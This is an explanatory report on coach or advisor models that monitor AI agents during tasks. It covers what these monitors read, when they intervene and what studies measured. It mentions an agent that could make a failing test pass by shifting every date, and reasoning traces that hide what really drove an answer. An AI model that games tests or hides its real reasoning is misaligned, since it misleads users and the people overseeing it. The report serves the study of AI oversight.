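# Communication between a task model and a coach model: what is shared, how it is read, and how far it is trusted

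## The proposal for a coach model, and the terms needed

A coach model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that watches another AI model at work and sends it questions, warnings or advice. The model being watched, which produces the answer or takes the action, is the task model. Both names come from a short design sketch in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm. According to the sketch, a model whose reasoning has gone wrong needs to be interrupted while it is still reasoning, because analysis afterwards comes too late to change the outcome.

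The sketch reports no experiments and does not claim that the idea is complete or sufficient. It also leaves open how the two models would communicate reliably, what information they would share and in what format, and how far the task model should trust what it receives. Most of the evidence on those questions comes from research on advisors, critics and feedback for language models, some of which resembles coaching only loosely.

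### How a task model works

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), selects a token, adds it to the passage and repeats. Each probability depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and on the text in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens. A coach's message usually reaches the task model as extra text in this window, alongside the user's instructions and the model's own earlier writing. The message stays there, so a mistaken hint can go on influencing the work long after the coach sent it.

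Engineers turn a language model into an agent by giving it tools and running it in a loop. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a program. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before writing its next request. The transcript is the full record of the task so far, including instructions, messages, tool calls and results. Many models also write out intermediate working, called the reasoning trace, before they answer or act. Traces often contain small markers such as "wait", after which the model may reconsider a step. A written marker gives the model's later steps something to refer back to, though a person might change course without putting the decision into words.

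In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can train a task model this way, and they can also train a coach by scoring its messages on how well the task model performs after reading them.

### A failing date test

This report uses one invented example throughout. A coding agent has to fix one failing test in a scheduling program. The test gives the program a time stamp of half past midnight on 1 March 2026 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The program should return 1 March but returns 28 February. The agent attributes the failure to the parser, the part of the program that turns text into dates. It rewrites the parser, runs the test, gets the same failure and starts another rewrite.

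The parser works correctly. The test fails because someone set its time zone to New York, which is five hours behind UTC at that time of year, so the same moment falls at 19:30 on the previous evening. Fixing this takes one line in the test's settings. The error is hard for the agent to notice because each step it takes would be sensible if the parser were at fault. Worse than wasting effort, the agent could add a day to every date the parser returns. The test would then pass, but the program would give the wrong day for most appointments.

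### What the proposal asks for

The sketch describes the same sort of error in a child. An eight-year-old went to fetch her grandparents in a crowded botanical garden. She looked at the street stall where she had last seen them, then climbed a hill to search from above. She had not seen them go into the exhibition hall. According to the sketch, full access to her thoughts would have explained the search later but not shortened it, while someone asking her where she was going, and why, might have ended it.

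In the proposed design, a lightweight companion model, the coach, monitors the task model for known failure patterns, such as confidence that exceeds competence, and responds with a well-timed question. It does not override the task model, and it needs no detailed knowledge of the task model's weights or internal states. It would learn which patterns of interaction tend to accompany drift, overconfidence or tunnel vision. Developers could also train separate coaches for different classes of failure and pair them with different task models as needed.

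In the date example, such a coach would not need any knowledge of time zones. It could detect that the agent is rewriting the same file after an identical failure, and ask what evidence points to the parser. This question takes little compute and leaves the task model to find the solution, but it helps only if the task model already has the necessary knowledge and has failed to use it. That is plausible for time zones, which appear very often in the code that models learn from. It is much less plausible for an undocumented rule in the company's booking system, because the agent could consider the question carefully and still lack the information to answer it.

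The sketch distinguishes coaching from established safety research on interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), corrigibility (the property of accepting correction from people) and formal alignment. It describes these as methods that shape a system from outside or at the design stage. That contrast is too sharp, because engineers can run some interpretability tools while a model is working, such as a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and flags a probable error. The coach differs from such tools because it sends something back to the task model during the task, and the task model has to use it.

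The sketch calls this approach relational, meaning that safety would come partly from how systems interact and adjust to each other. *Relational alignment* (Bharadwaj, 2025) applies the word to people and AI systems. This conference abstract treats their interaction as a relationship that changes over time, and proposes friction, memory and feedback as things a designer can adjust. Friction is a useful notion for coaching because a coach's question is designed to slow an agent that would otherwise proceed. The abstract offers design principles and a demonstration, but no measurements of whether friction improves results.

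An intervention here means any message or action by the coach that changes what the task model does next, so a message that changes nothing does not count. The essay *Can you care without feeling* describes a language model that misread figures in a table, apologized politely when corrected, and later needed the same correction again. Similarly, the agent might thank the coach for a helpful question and then return to the parser.

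The essay's remedy is memory, so that feedback persists. A commenter points out that a system with lasting memory may also preserve a misunderstanding, which a user can now escape by starting a new conversation. Both points apply to a coach, because its good advice has to last long enough to change the work and its bad advice has to be removable.

### Scores, choices and assignments

Several other kinds of model also evaluate or direct the work of a language model. They differ from a coach in what they produce.

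| Role | Output | In the date example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A score, mostly for use in training | Gives the parser patch 0.2 out of 1 |
| Judge | A choice between candidate answers | Prefers the second patch to the first |
| Orchestrator | An assignment of work | Hands the test to a different agent |
| Coach | A message to the task model during the work | Asks which time zone the test uses |

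One underlying model can fill more than one of these roles. A judge acts as a coach if it explains why it rejected a patch and the agent receives the explanation in time to revise. Research on critics and judges is therefore useful evidence about coaches, though a model that reliably picks the better of two finished patches may still be poor at explaining to an agent what to do about a half-finished one.

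A coach is also similar to an orchestrator. SOFAI, a framework described in IBM's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, gauges the complexity of a request, selects a solver or a combination of solvers, decides when to escalate, and oversees the result. This oversight resembles coaching, but an orchestrator can replace a solver that performs poorly, while a coach can only send text that the task model may follow, misread or ignore. Trust therefore matters much more in the coaching design.

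### Why use a separate model

The proposal gives two reasons for placing the coach outside the task model. The main one is that a coach is not caught up in pursuing the goal, so it may notice that the goal no longer fits the facts. In the date example, the agent chooses each step from a context full of its own statements that the parser is broken, and those statements make further work on the parser more likely. A coach that starts from the failing test, without the agent's commentary, does not start out assuming that the parser is broken.

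However, a separate coach does not necessarily have a different view. A coach that reads the agent's entire reasoning trace may adopt the agent's premise. If the two models learned from similar data, they may also have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. *Cognitive exhaustion and engineered trust* suggests replacing one large model with a set of modules that specialise in different domains and start from divergent assumptions. That is a reasonable aim, but it requires a source of divergence, such as different training, instructions or information. Two copies of one model that read the same transcript will diverge very little.

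The other reason given is that a small companion may need less computation than building all of this self-monitoring into the main model. How much less depends on how often the coach reads and how much it reads each time. If a transcript grows to 100,000 tokens and the coach rereads all of it after every 10,000, the coach will have read 550,000 tokens by the end. If its price per token is a tenth of the task model's, the reading costs as much as 55,000 tokens of input to the task model, which many developers would accept. At an equal price, it costs as much as 550,000 tokens, more than five times the length of the final transcript. Developers can reduce these costs by reusing the stored computation for text the coach has already read, or by giving it less to read.

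A coach model also helps the many developers who can use the task model only through a company's online service and cannot change its weights. They can still choose, instruct or train a coach of their own.

### The case for building the skill in

A rival view is that the task model should learn to manage its own reasoning. Psychologists call thinking about one's own thinking metacognition. It includes noticing doubt, deciding to check a result, and giving up on an approach that isn't working. Much of the skill is remembering to do these things at the right moment. They become automatic for people with practice, which may be why few texts describe them. Most writing leaves reasoning implicit and shows even less of how it was managed, so a model that learns mainly from text has less to learn this skill from. Reinforcement learning could help, although some researchers suspect that it mostly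 teaches a model which skills to use and when, from those it has already learned from text.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta et al., 2025) provides some direct evidence that people monitor and organise their thinking more than models do. It compared reasoning traces from 18 models with records of people thinking aloud on the same problems. The true difference may be larger than the records suggest, because people do not voice habits that have become automatic. It may also have shrunk since, because the models are from 2025 or earlier and developers have been working on this weakness through training, prompts and additional checking steps.

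If that work succeeds, a separate coach will have less to do. An agent that pauses after the second identical failure and lists alternatives to a broken parser does not need a coach to tell it to. With the skill built in, the agent can also stop sooner, because no second model has to read the transcript first. Supporters expect safety benefits too, because a model that checks itself may avoid actions it would reject on reflection. They concede that the same skill would make models more capable in general, which could hasten the dangers that worry safety researchers. It would not necessarily cure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, if developers keep rewarding models for pleasing people.

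The two routes overlap. One complaint about current models is that when they pursue a second line of thought, they too readily accept its conclusion, even if the first was better. A coach's message is in effect a second line of thought from outside, so a task model with this weakness would drop a correct diagnosis as soon as the coach questioned it. The task model needs calibrated trust, which means giving advice the weight that its measured reliability justifies. This is itself a metacognitive skill, so a coach can offer an outside reading of the situation but cannot fully replace the task model's own judgement.

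### A light coach or a strong one

The coach in the sketch is a light model, but products have tended to use stronger ones. In Anthropic's advisor tool, for example, the task model consults an advisor at least as capable as itself. Research has not settled on either arrangement, and the Advisor Models method trains a small model to steer a larger one.

Much of the disagreement is about what the coach is for. Detecting that an agent is stuck can be much easier than working out why. A small model might learn to recognise three failed edits in a row, and in the date example its question could be enough. A stronger model could find the time-zone setting and name it, which would also help an agent that did not know where to look. But it would cost more, and its mistakes would be more persuasive. It would also need access to the test's settings, whereas a coach that only counts failed edits can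 work from a short log of recent actions.

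## Choosing what the coach sees

A coach can only respond to what its developer gives it to read. The options range from the task model's finished answer to the numbers the model computes internally. Richer views let the coach detect more kinds of error, but they take more work to read, and some of them include the task model's mistakes along with the evidence. The table applies each view to a version of the date example in which the agent opened the test's settings early on and overlooked the time zone.

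| View | What the coach reads | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | A patch that adds a day to every date, and a passing test | The failed rewrites before it |
| Agent's own summary | A claim that the parser mishandles midnight | Any mention of time zones |
| Recent excerpt | Two parser edits, each followed by the same failure | The settings file, opened much earlier |
| Full transcript | All actions and results, including the settings file | Files that the agent never opened |
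| Reasoning trace | The agent's argument for blaming the parser | Influences that the agent did not write down |
| Internal activations | A signal that an error is likely | What the error is |

### From the final answer to the full transcript

The final answer takes the fewest tokens to share, often a few hundred. It suits a last check before the agent hands over its work, but it comes too late to save any effort, and in the date example it looks like a success. The coach also needs to see the user's instructions along with the answer. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) recorded 384 runs of an agent that explored real software projects and wrote conclusions about them without changing any code, and other language models scored the conclusions. With GPT-4o as the task model, the conclusions scored 0.845 out of 1 for being based on code the agent had read,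 but only 0.174 for relevance to the task. A coach that checked those conclusions against the code without knowing what the user had asked for could easily have approved them.

A summary can reach the coach while the task is still under way, but its writer has to decide what matters before anyone knows what went wrong. If a time zone setting causes a repeated failure and the task model attributes it to the parser, the model's summary will be about the parser. A separate summarising model is more likely to record that the same failure came back, but it may still leave out the time zone, because the setting is one unremarkable line in a file.

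Periodic excerpts avoid that problem for recent events, because the coach reads the original text. They are good at exposing loops, and they limit how much the coach reads on long tasks. If a transcript grows to n tokens and the coach rereads all of it after every k tokens, the coach reads n(n + k)/2k tokens in total. For 100,000 tokens checked every 10,000, that is the 550,000 tokens calculated earlier. If the coach read only the latest 5,000 tokens at each check, it would read 50,000. When the transcript doubles in length, the total for excerpts doubles to 100,000, while the total for full rereading rises almost fourfold to 2.1 million.

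A bare log of actions is even shorter, but it has to record what each action touched and returned. In Zhuo and Liu's runs, two tools for reading code made up 80.1% of all calls, regardless of the model, so a coach would have learned very little from a list of tool names. Time stamps are not much more informative. For GPT-4.1, the time a turn took correlated only weakly with how much the model wrote (r = 0.397), and a long pause could equally have come from a busy server.

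The full transcript lets the coach connect events that are far apart. In the date example, it could compare the settings file from the start of the task with the failure an hour later. But the coach can overlook one line in 100,000 tokens, just as the agent did. If the agent never opened the settings file, the transcript does not contain the time zone. A strong coach might still suspect a time zone problem, because a time stamp half an hour after midnight came back as the previous day.

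### How Anthropic's advisor tool works

Anthropic released its advisor tool in April 2026 and chose the full transcript. The company calls the task model the executor and the coach the advisor. Its models come in several classes, from Haiku, the cheapest, through Sonnet and Opus to Fable. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the current documentation, a consultation has five steps:

1. The task model calls the advisor as it would call any other tool, but with an empty request. Nothing that it puts in the request reaches the advisor.
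2. Anthropic's server assembles the transcript. This includes the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the tools, all earlier messages and tool results, and the text that the task model has written so far in the current turn.
3. The advisor reads the transcript as quoted material, under separate instructions from Anthropic. It has no tools, so it cannot open a file or run a test.
4. The advisor reasons and then writes its advice. The server drops the reasoning and passes on only the advice.
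5. The task model, which has been waiting, continues with the advice in its context.

Anthropic does not explain why the request has to be empty, but the date example suggests a reason. An agent that could write its own request might ask how to make the parser handle times just after midnight. The advisor could answer that question well without helping the agent notice the time zone. The agent has to judge what is relevant in order to choose what to report, and in this case its judgment is wrong. An automatic transcript also means the task model doesn't have to write a report, and it includes failed attempts that a report might leave out.

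The task model can still add to what the advisor reads, but it cannot remove anything. Anthropic suggests instructing it to make a second call to raise any conflict between its evidence and the advice. Since the request is always empty, the task model has to describe the conflict in its ordinary text before calling. Developers can also add text for the advisor. In Anthropic's tests, the best way to get shorter advice was to add a line to the user's message that addressed the advisor directly.

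Because the advisor has no tools, it depends on what the agent has already looked at. Anthropic recommends first consulting it after a few exploratory reads, when the transcript contains something to advise on. If the time zone might be the problem, the advisor can tell the agent to inspect the settings but cannot inspect them itself. Having no tools makes the advisor simpler and safer to run, but leaves some of its advice unverified.

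Dropping the reasoning keeps the message short. The advisor typically writes 1,400 to 1,800 tokens in total, of which 400 to 700 are advice. The task model therefore receives little of the argument behind the advice, which may make it harder to distinguish a well-supported recommendation from a guess. With the newest Opus model as advisor, the advice comes back encrypted, so the task model can read it but the developer's program cannot. A developer who wants to study which advice helped has to choose an advisor that returns plain text, such as Opus 4.8.

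The advisor can write much more on hard problems. In one of Anthropic's tests, it averaged between about 4,200 and 5,900 tokens per call. A limit of 2,048 tokens reduced these averages to about a seventh, and almost no advice was cut off. Anthropic detected no loss of quality, but with 40 problems per setting, the test could have missed a modest one.

Longer transcripts cost more for the advisor to read. Developers can have the server store the advisor's earlier reading for reuse, which saves money from about the third call in a conversation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the advisor instead processes the whole transcript afresh at each call, according to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*. If the transcript is too long for the advisor's context window, the call fails and the task model continues without advice. This is most likely on the longest tasks,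 where the agent has had the most time to go wrong. A developer could send excerpts at that point.

### What the advisor tool has achieved

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), the launch announcement, gives results for the first pairings, all with Opus 4.6 as the advisor. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher with the advisor than alone, and each task cost 11.9% less. The scores are averages over five trials on 300 problems, so the gain is about eight problems per trial.

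However, the two runs differed in more than the advisor. Sonnet could reason at length before acting when it ran without the advisor, but in the advised run this reasoning was turned off and Sonnet was given a special coding prompt. Turning off reasoning saves tokens, which may explain part of the lower cost, and the prompt may explain part of the higher score.

Haiku's result is easier to interpret. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the advisor. Reasoning was off in both runs, and the advised Haiku did not use the special prompt. The test had 1,266 problems with one attempt at each, so a gain of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Haiku with the advisor cost 85% less per task than Sonnet alone but scored 29% lower, which implies a Sonnet score of about 58%.

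Anthropic's *Claude models explained* reports a newer result on SWE-bench Pro, another programming test. Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor came within 10% of the score Fable 5 got alone, at 63% of the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* puts it at about 92% of Fable 5's solo score, with roughly one consultation per task. Neither comparison includes a score for Sonnet 5 alone, so they don't show how much the advisor contributed.

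All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the tool and advises developers to test it on their own work. Anthropic also says the benefit shrinks as the task model's ability approaches the advisor's. Haiku's large gain and Sonnet's small one fit this pattern, though they were measured on different tests.

In the launch results, the advised models had extended reasoning turned off, so the advisor saw their actions, results and ordinary text but no separate reasoning trace. Coaching evidently keeps some of its value without one. But the advisor had the same view in every comparison, so the results cannot separate the value of the full transcript from the value of a stronger model.

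### Judges that read every turn

In Anthropic's tool, the coach reads everything, but only when the task model calls it. Zhuo and Liu's Coach-Judge pipeline, published in June 2026, monitors the code-exploring agent from their main study. It follows every turn and condenses what it passes on.

After each turn, the pipeline writes a short record of what the agent was trying to do, the action it took and the result. A panel of judges then reads the task, the recent records, and the agent's latest reasoning and action. The judges are all DeepSeek-V3 with different instructions. Two of them assess every turn, one for overall progress and one for bias in the agent's reasoning. Up to four others join when relevant, for example when the agent reports a conclusion or recovers from an error. The pipeline combines their ratings and brief reasons into a report but doesn't average the ratings into a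 score.

The coach, which also runs on DeepSeek-V3, receives this report and the agent's current action. By default it does nothing, but it can attach a hint to the next tool result or reject the agent's attempt to finish, so the agent keeps working.

Zhuo and Liu tested the pipeline in 24 runs with GPT-4.1 as the task model. The coached agent took 2.5 times as many turns and opened 3.4 times as many files as GPT-4.1 alone, but its conclusions were less well supported by the code. Scores for this support were mostly between 0.85 and 0.95 without coaching, but the median with coaching was about 0.68. The extra turns contained less close reading and more attempts to conclude, which the coach kept rejecting. Some runs continued until they hit the 100-turn limit.

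One possible cause is that the coach saw the judges' opinions of a conclusion but not the full transcript. It could tell the agent that the evidence was thin, but could not name the file that would strengthen it. Zhuo and Liu point to a related problem, that merging several criticisms into one instruction can lose the most important one.

The result could have other explanations. When the agent's context filled up, the software dropped older material, so a long coached run could lose evidence that a short run still had. The coach's power to refuse a conclusion may also have done harm, regardless of what the coach read. The study did not compare the same coach with and without the transcript, and it used only one task model and automated scoring. Its results are a reason not to assume that closer monitoring improves the work, but they do not establish whether summaries are worse than transcripts.

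The pipeline also needs many model calls. Each turn uses at least two judges and the coach, so a 40-turn run takes at least 120 calls, although each call reads relatively little. In the date example, the judges would probably notice the stalled progress after the second identical failure. The time zone would be harder to recover, because the record of the turn in which the agent opened the settings might show only that it had read the test's configuration.

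### What the reasoning trace can and cannot tell a coach

The Coach-Judge panel reads the agent's reasoning, and Anthropic's advisor probably also reads any reasoning the model produces. Anthropic does not list reasoning among the things the server sends, but its suggested prompt for Haiku states that the advisor receives it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Advisor tool* also warned that deleting old reasoning changes the transcript quoted to the advisor.

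The reasoning trace can show an error before the agent acts on it. If the agent writes that the parser must be at fault because midnight is an unusual case, the coach can see that no test supports this and ask about it before the agent rewrites the parser. A transcript of actions would show only that the agent had opened the parser.

This works best if the trace is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually led to the answer. Monitorability is a looser requirement, met when a reader can use the trace to detect something in particular, such as an untested assumption. Suppose a code comment describing the parser as unreliable leads the agent to blame it. If the trace mentions only the unusual time, it is not faithful. The coach can still see that the diagnosis lacks support, so the trace is monitorable for that purpose, but a question about midnight might not change a belief that came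 from the comment.

Researchers can test faithfulness by altering a step in the trace and letting the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the step may not have mattered, but the model may also have corrected the alteration. Zhuo and Liu cite earlier research reporting that written reasoning often has no causal link to the answer, so altering intermediate steps may not change it. Researchers can also plant a clue in the task and count how often the clue appears in the trace when the model follows it.

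Their own 2026 study measured how far the agent relied on the code in front of it and how far on what the model had learned in training. Several of the projects, such as Flask and scikit-learn, are so widely used that they were probably in the training data. A judge model scored 7,193 navigation steps and 929 pieces of written reasoning, with higher scores for closer reliance on the code. Steps that followed a link from one piece of code to another averaged 0.827, compared with 0.525 for working notes and 0.497 for conclusions. A good part of what the agent wrote therefore seems to have come from memory, and a coach could not trace that part to a source in the transcript.

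In some runs, Zhuo and Liu told the agent to treat what it already knew as weak intuition and to base its claims on the code. The agent's route through the code hardly changed, and they concluded that the instruction affected what the agent wrote more than where it looked. The scores come from a single judge model, and the agent wrote its reasoning as a short visible note before each action, with any longer reasoning mode switched off. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the long traces of current reasoning models.

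They do suggest that a coach should check statements in the trace against the record of actions. If the agent writes that it has ruled out the settings, the coach can check whether it opened the settings file. A developer can also measure how faithful the traces are for the task model they intend to use. In the date example, they could add the comment about the unreliable parser to half of the test runs. If the agent blames the parser more often in those runs but rarely mentions the comment, its traces are a poor guide to what influenced it.

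Traces can also be several times longer than the rest of the transcript, so reading them takes more compute. Some companies show customers only a summary of the trace, or none of it.

Internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing its context, can give the coach information that doesn't depend on the text. Engineers can train a small classifier on activations from successful and failed runs, and have it alert the coach when the current activations resemble those from failures. Such a classifier might raise an alarm while the agent is still writing confidently about the parser. Its alarm would not include any information about the time zone, so the coach would still need some text to say anything useful.

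The task model produces its activations anyway, so a small classifier can read them with little extra computation. The greater difficulties are getting access to the model's internals, finding labelled examples to train the classifier, and retraining it whenever the task model changes. Customers who use a model through an online service usually can't access its internals. Zhuo and Liu, who chose to study agents from the outside, add that internal analysis tells us more directly about the underlying model than about the whole agent, whose behaviour also depends on its tools and instructions. The coach can also send its message through activations, but that is a separate design choice.

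### More context, less independence

A coach may adopt the task model's premise, which resembles what psychologists call anchoring, where an early figure or opinion influences later judgements. Anthropic's advisor is partly protected because it reads the transcript as quoted material and doesn't have to continue it as its own work. It is hard to tell from the published results how much this helps.

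The risk is probably greatest when both models are the same. Anthropic recommends pairing Opus with a second Opus when an independent check matters more than cost. The second copy starts fresh and has different instructions, which may be enough to catch careless mistakes. But it reads the whole conversation and has the same training, so their errors are still likely to be correlated.

Hiding the reasoning from the coach can also lead to bad advice, because traces contain good reasons for choices that look odd. If the agent has already run the test in UTC and seen it fail in the same way, a coach that can't see the agent's notes might keep suggesting that the time zone is the cause. This would waste the agent's time or persuade it to abandon a correct diagnosis.

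Neither Anthropic's comparisons nor the Coach-Judge study measured this trade-off, because neither varied what the coach saw while keeping everything else fixed. A developer could measure it using saved runs whose cause of failure is known. The same coach would read each run twice, in separate sessions, once in full and once with the agent's commentary removed but all actions and results left in. If the coach names the true cause more often without the commentary, the commentary is misleading it. The test should also include runs in which the agent was on the right track, to show how often each version leads the coach to object to good work.

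The coach can also combine the two views. It first reads the task, the actions and the results, and writes down its own diagnosis. It then reads the agent's reasoning and compares it with that diagnosis. This requires an additional pass, and it does not help with mistakes that both models would make from the same facts. In the date example, the coach could notice the New York setting on the first pass, before reading any argument that the parser is at fault. On the second pass, it would learn whether the agent had considered the time zone and rejected it, or had never thought of it.

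## Deciding when the coach speaks

A coach that has identified the New York time zone has to decide whether to mention it now, later or not at all. An early message could save the agent several rewrites of the parser, but it could also interrupt the agent when it was about to check the settings anyway. Developers can trigger a message in four main ways, and they can combine them.

| Trigger | In the date example | Main weakness |
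|---|---|---|
| The task model asks | The agent requests advice before rewriting the parser again | An agent that is sure of a wrong diagnosis does not ask |
| The coach interrupts | The coach steps in after the second identical failure | A false alarm can derail good work |
| Fixed schedule | The coach comments every ten steps | The timing ignores how the work is going |
| Uncertainty threshold | Software calls the coach when the agent is torn between the parser and the settings | A confident mistake does not set it off |

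### Requests and schedules

The task model can decide when to ask the coach for help, as in Anthropic's advisor tool. This is easy to build, but the task model has to notice that it needs help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withheld information that agents needed and measured whether they asked for it. The agents passed 75–89% of tasks when given all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask.

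Models can also ask for help too often. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), seven models could answer a question themselves or consult an expert for a points penalty. All seven sometimes consulted the expert even when doing so guaranteed a lower score, at rates between 20.8% and 94.1% when the penalty was highest. The two tests are compatible, because a model may accept offered help too readily and still fail to notice a gap in what it knows.

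A schedule doesn't depend on the task model's judgement. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., 2026) describes two simple schedules. In one, the coach speaks once, at a random step within a preset window. In the other, it has a fixed chance of speaking at every step. Either can work better than letting the task model ask, but the result depends on the window or probability the developer picks.

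*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter et al., 2026) leaves the decision of when to speak to a small controller called ARIA. Before each new instruction, when progress stalls and before the final delivery, ARIA either stays silent or has a stronger model, the advisor, advise the task model. Its choice depends on how far the task has got, whether recent output contained an error and whether the advisor has already spoken, which together give only 24 possible situations. ARIA learns the value of speaking in each situation from past tasks, based on whether the task succeeded, minus a penalty for every consultation.

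On 50 programming problems, the task model alone solved 18% and the advisor alone solved 62%. With ARIA, the pair solved 48% at about half the advisor's cost. ARIA also balanced success against cost better than fixed schedules, letting a model decide when to consult, or giving a similar amount of advice at random moments. The comparison with random advice suggests that timing mattered, not just access to a stronger model, although the test sets had only 40 or 50 tasks each.

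### Measuring uncertainty

In two papers from NeurIPS 2025 workshops, *Player-Coach Teamwork* and *Improving LLM Reasoning under Uncertainty with Coach-Player Multi-agent*, the system calls the Coach when the task model's uncertainty is high. The task model, called the Player, works through a task step by step. The Coach might clarify the goal or point out something the Player has overlooked. The system adds this feedback directly to the Player's context.

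The trigger combines two measures of how the model spreads probability over its options. Normalised entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ divided by log k, where k is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability of option i. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. The margin is the difference in probability between the two most likely options.

Suppose the agent in the date example gives probabilities of 0.45 to editing the parser, 0.40 to opening the settings, 0.10 to rerunning the test and 0.05 to asking the user. The normalised entropy is 0.80 and the margin is 0.05, so the agent is undecided and a coach could usefully influence its choice. If the agent instead gives 0.94 to editing the parser and 0.02 to each of the other actions, the entropy is 0.21 and the margin is 0.92. The trigger would then not call the coach, even though the agent is wrong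 and needs help more than in the first case.

The papers tested the system on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks such as finding and moving objects. Their abstracts report higher success rates and shorter runs than agents working alone, without additional training, but do not give the size of either gain. The method needs the task model's probabilities, which many online services do not provide.

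How well an uncertainty threshold works depends on how closely the model's confidence matches its actual success. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold at which an agent should hand over to a stronger model, but in its simulations the method fails when the agent's confidence is miscalibrated. Sowietzki and colleagues add that uncertainty does not show whether advice would be useful. An agent may recover by itself when it is uncertain, or benefit from advice even when it is confident.

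### When speaking helps on balance

Any trigger will sometimes send a message to an agent that was doing well. To find out whether a coach helps overall, a developer can run the same tasks with and without it and sort them into four groups.

| | Fails with the coach | Succeeds with the coach |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without the coach** | A | C (recoveries) |
| **Succeeds without the coach** | B (disruptions) | D |

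Three rates follow from the table. The failure rate without the coach is p = (A + C)/N. The recovery rate is r = C/(A + C), the share of failing tasks that the coach rescues. The disruption rate is d = B/(B + D), the share of successful tasks that it spoils. The coach adds C successes and removes B, so the change in the success rate is (C − B)/N. Written with the three rates, this is

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

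The change is positive when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d, which rearranges to p > d/(r + d). The task model therefore has to fail often enough for the rescues to outnumber the disruptions.

Suppose a coding agent fails on 30 of 100 bugs. Coaching turns 9 of those failures into successes (r = 0.3) and 7 of the 70 successes into failures (d = 0.1), for a net gain of two fixed bugs. At these rates, coaching helps only if the agent alone fails on more than 0.1/0.4, or 25%, of bugs. If a better agent fails on only 20 bugs and both rates stay the same, coaching fixes 6 failures but causes 8, for a net loss of two. A developer who upgrades the task model therefore has to measure again whether the coach helps.

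The formula weights every task equally and leaves out the cost of running the coach. If a disruption is twice as bad as a missed rescue, d counts double and the threshold in this example rises to 40%. A more sensitive trigger makes the coach speak in more failing runs, which tends to raise r, but also in more good runs, which tends to raise d.

Reports on monitoring systems often omit disruptions. *Wink* (2026) describes a monitor that interrupts misbehaving coding agents, and reports that 90.93% of runs with one intervention recovered. A run counts as recovered if a language model acting as judge finds that the same misbehaviour did not return. Some of those agents would have recovered without help, so the figure is not r, and it gives no indication of d.

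### The Intervention Paradox

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, proposed this formula and tested a coach that interrupts when a critic predicts that a run will fail. The critic was a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained on 7,636 steps from agents' runs on two sets of questions, labelling each step by whether the run succeeded. They used separate tasks for training and testing.

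On 1,372 test steps, the critic had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that the critic gives a higher risk score to a random step from a failing run than to one from a successful run. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the system intervened in one of two ways. Rollback undid the agent's last action and let it try again. Append kept the action but added a standard warning that it might lead to failure and asked the agent to reconsider. The researchers tested each method with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities calibrated to reduce overconfidence, for a total of four versions. Each version could intervene at most three times per task.

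They used three task models and three tests. HotPotQA consists of questions that require combining several facts, GAIA contains research tasks for AI assistants, and ALFWorld is the household game.

| Test | Task model | Success alone (%) | Success across the four versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7–54.7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7–70.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7–38.5 |
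| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9–14.5 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3–31.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2–16.7 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9–8.6 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4–15.8 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3–16.6 |

No version improved on the task model alone on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 fell by about 26 points on HotPotQA even with the least harmful version. The share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, because repeated interventions used up its limited steps. The only statistically significant gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld with warnings based on the raw probabilities.

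According to Vasudev and colleagues, all the disruptions came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would have succeeded at once. In one case, the agent immediately gave the correct year, 1974, but after three interventions it searched at length and answered 2004.

Frequent interventions explain only part of MiniMax's collapse. Calibration cut interventions by 71% for GLM-4.7 but by only 3% for MiniMax. Yet even with the raw probabilities, when the critic intervened about 2.5 times per task, GLM-4.7's performance on HotPotQA did not drop under rollback. The two models evidently react very differently to interruption.

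#### The ALFWorld pilot

Before the full ALFWorld test, a pilot of 50 tasks with Qwen-3-8B gave p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The threshold is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82, which is below p, so intervention should help. The predicted gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points.

The pilot showed a gain of 4.7 points from rollback, but this doesn't confirm the prediction, since both figures come from the same runs. The full test of 202 tasks is a better check. The paper's text gives a gain of 4.7 points there too, but its results table shows a rise from 5.8% to 7.9%, or 2.1 points. By the table's figures, the pilot got the direction right but overestimated the gain. Its estimate was unlikely to be precise, because the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks per round, and d depends entirely on those successes.

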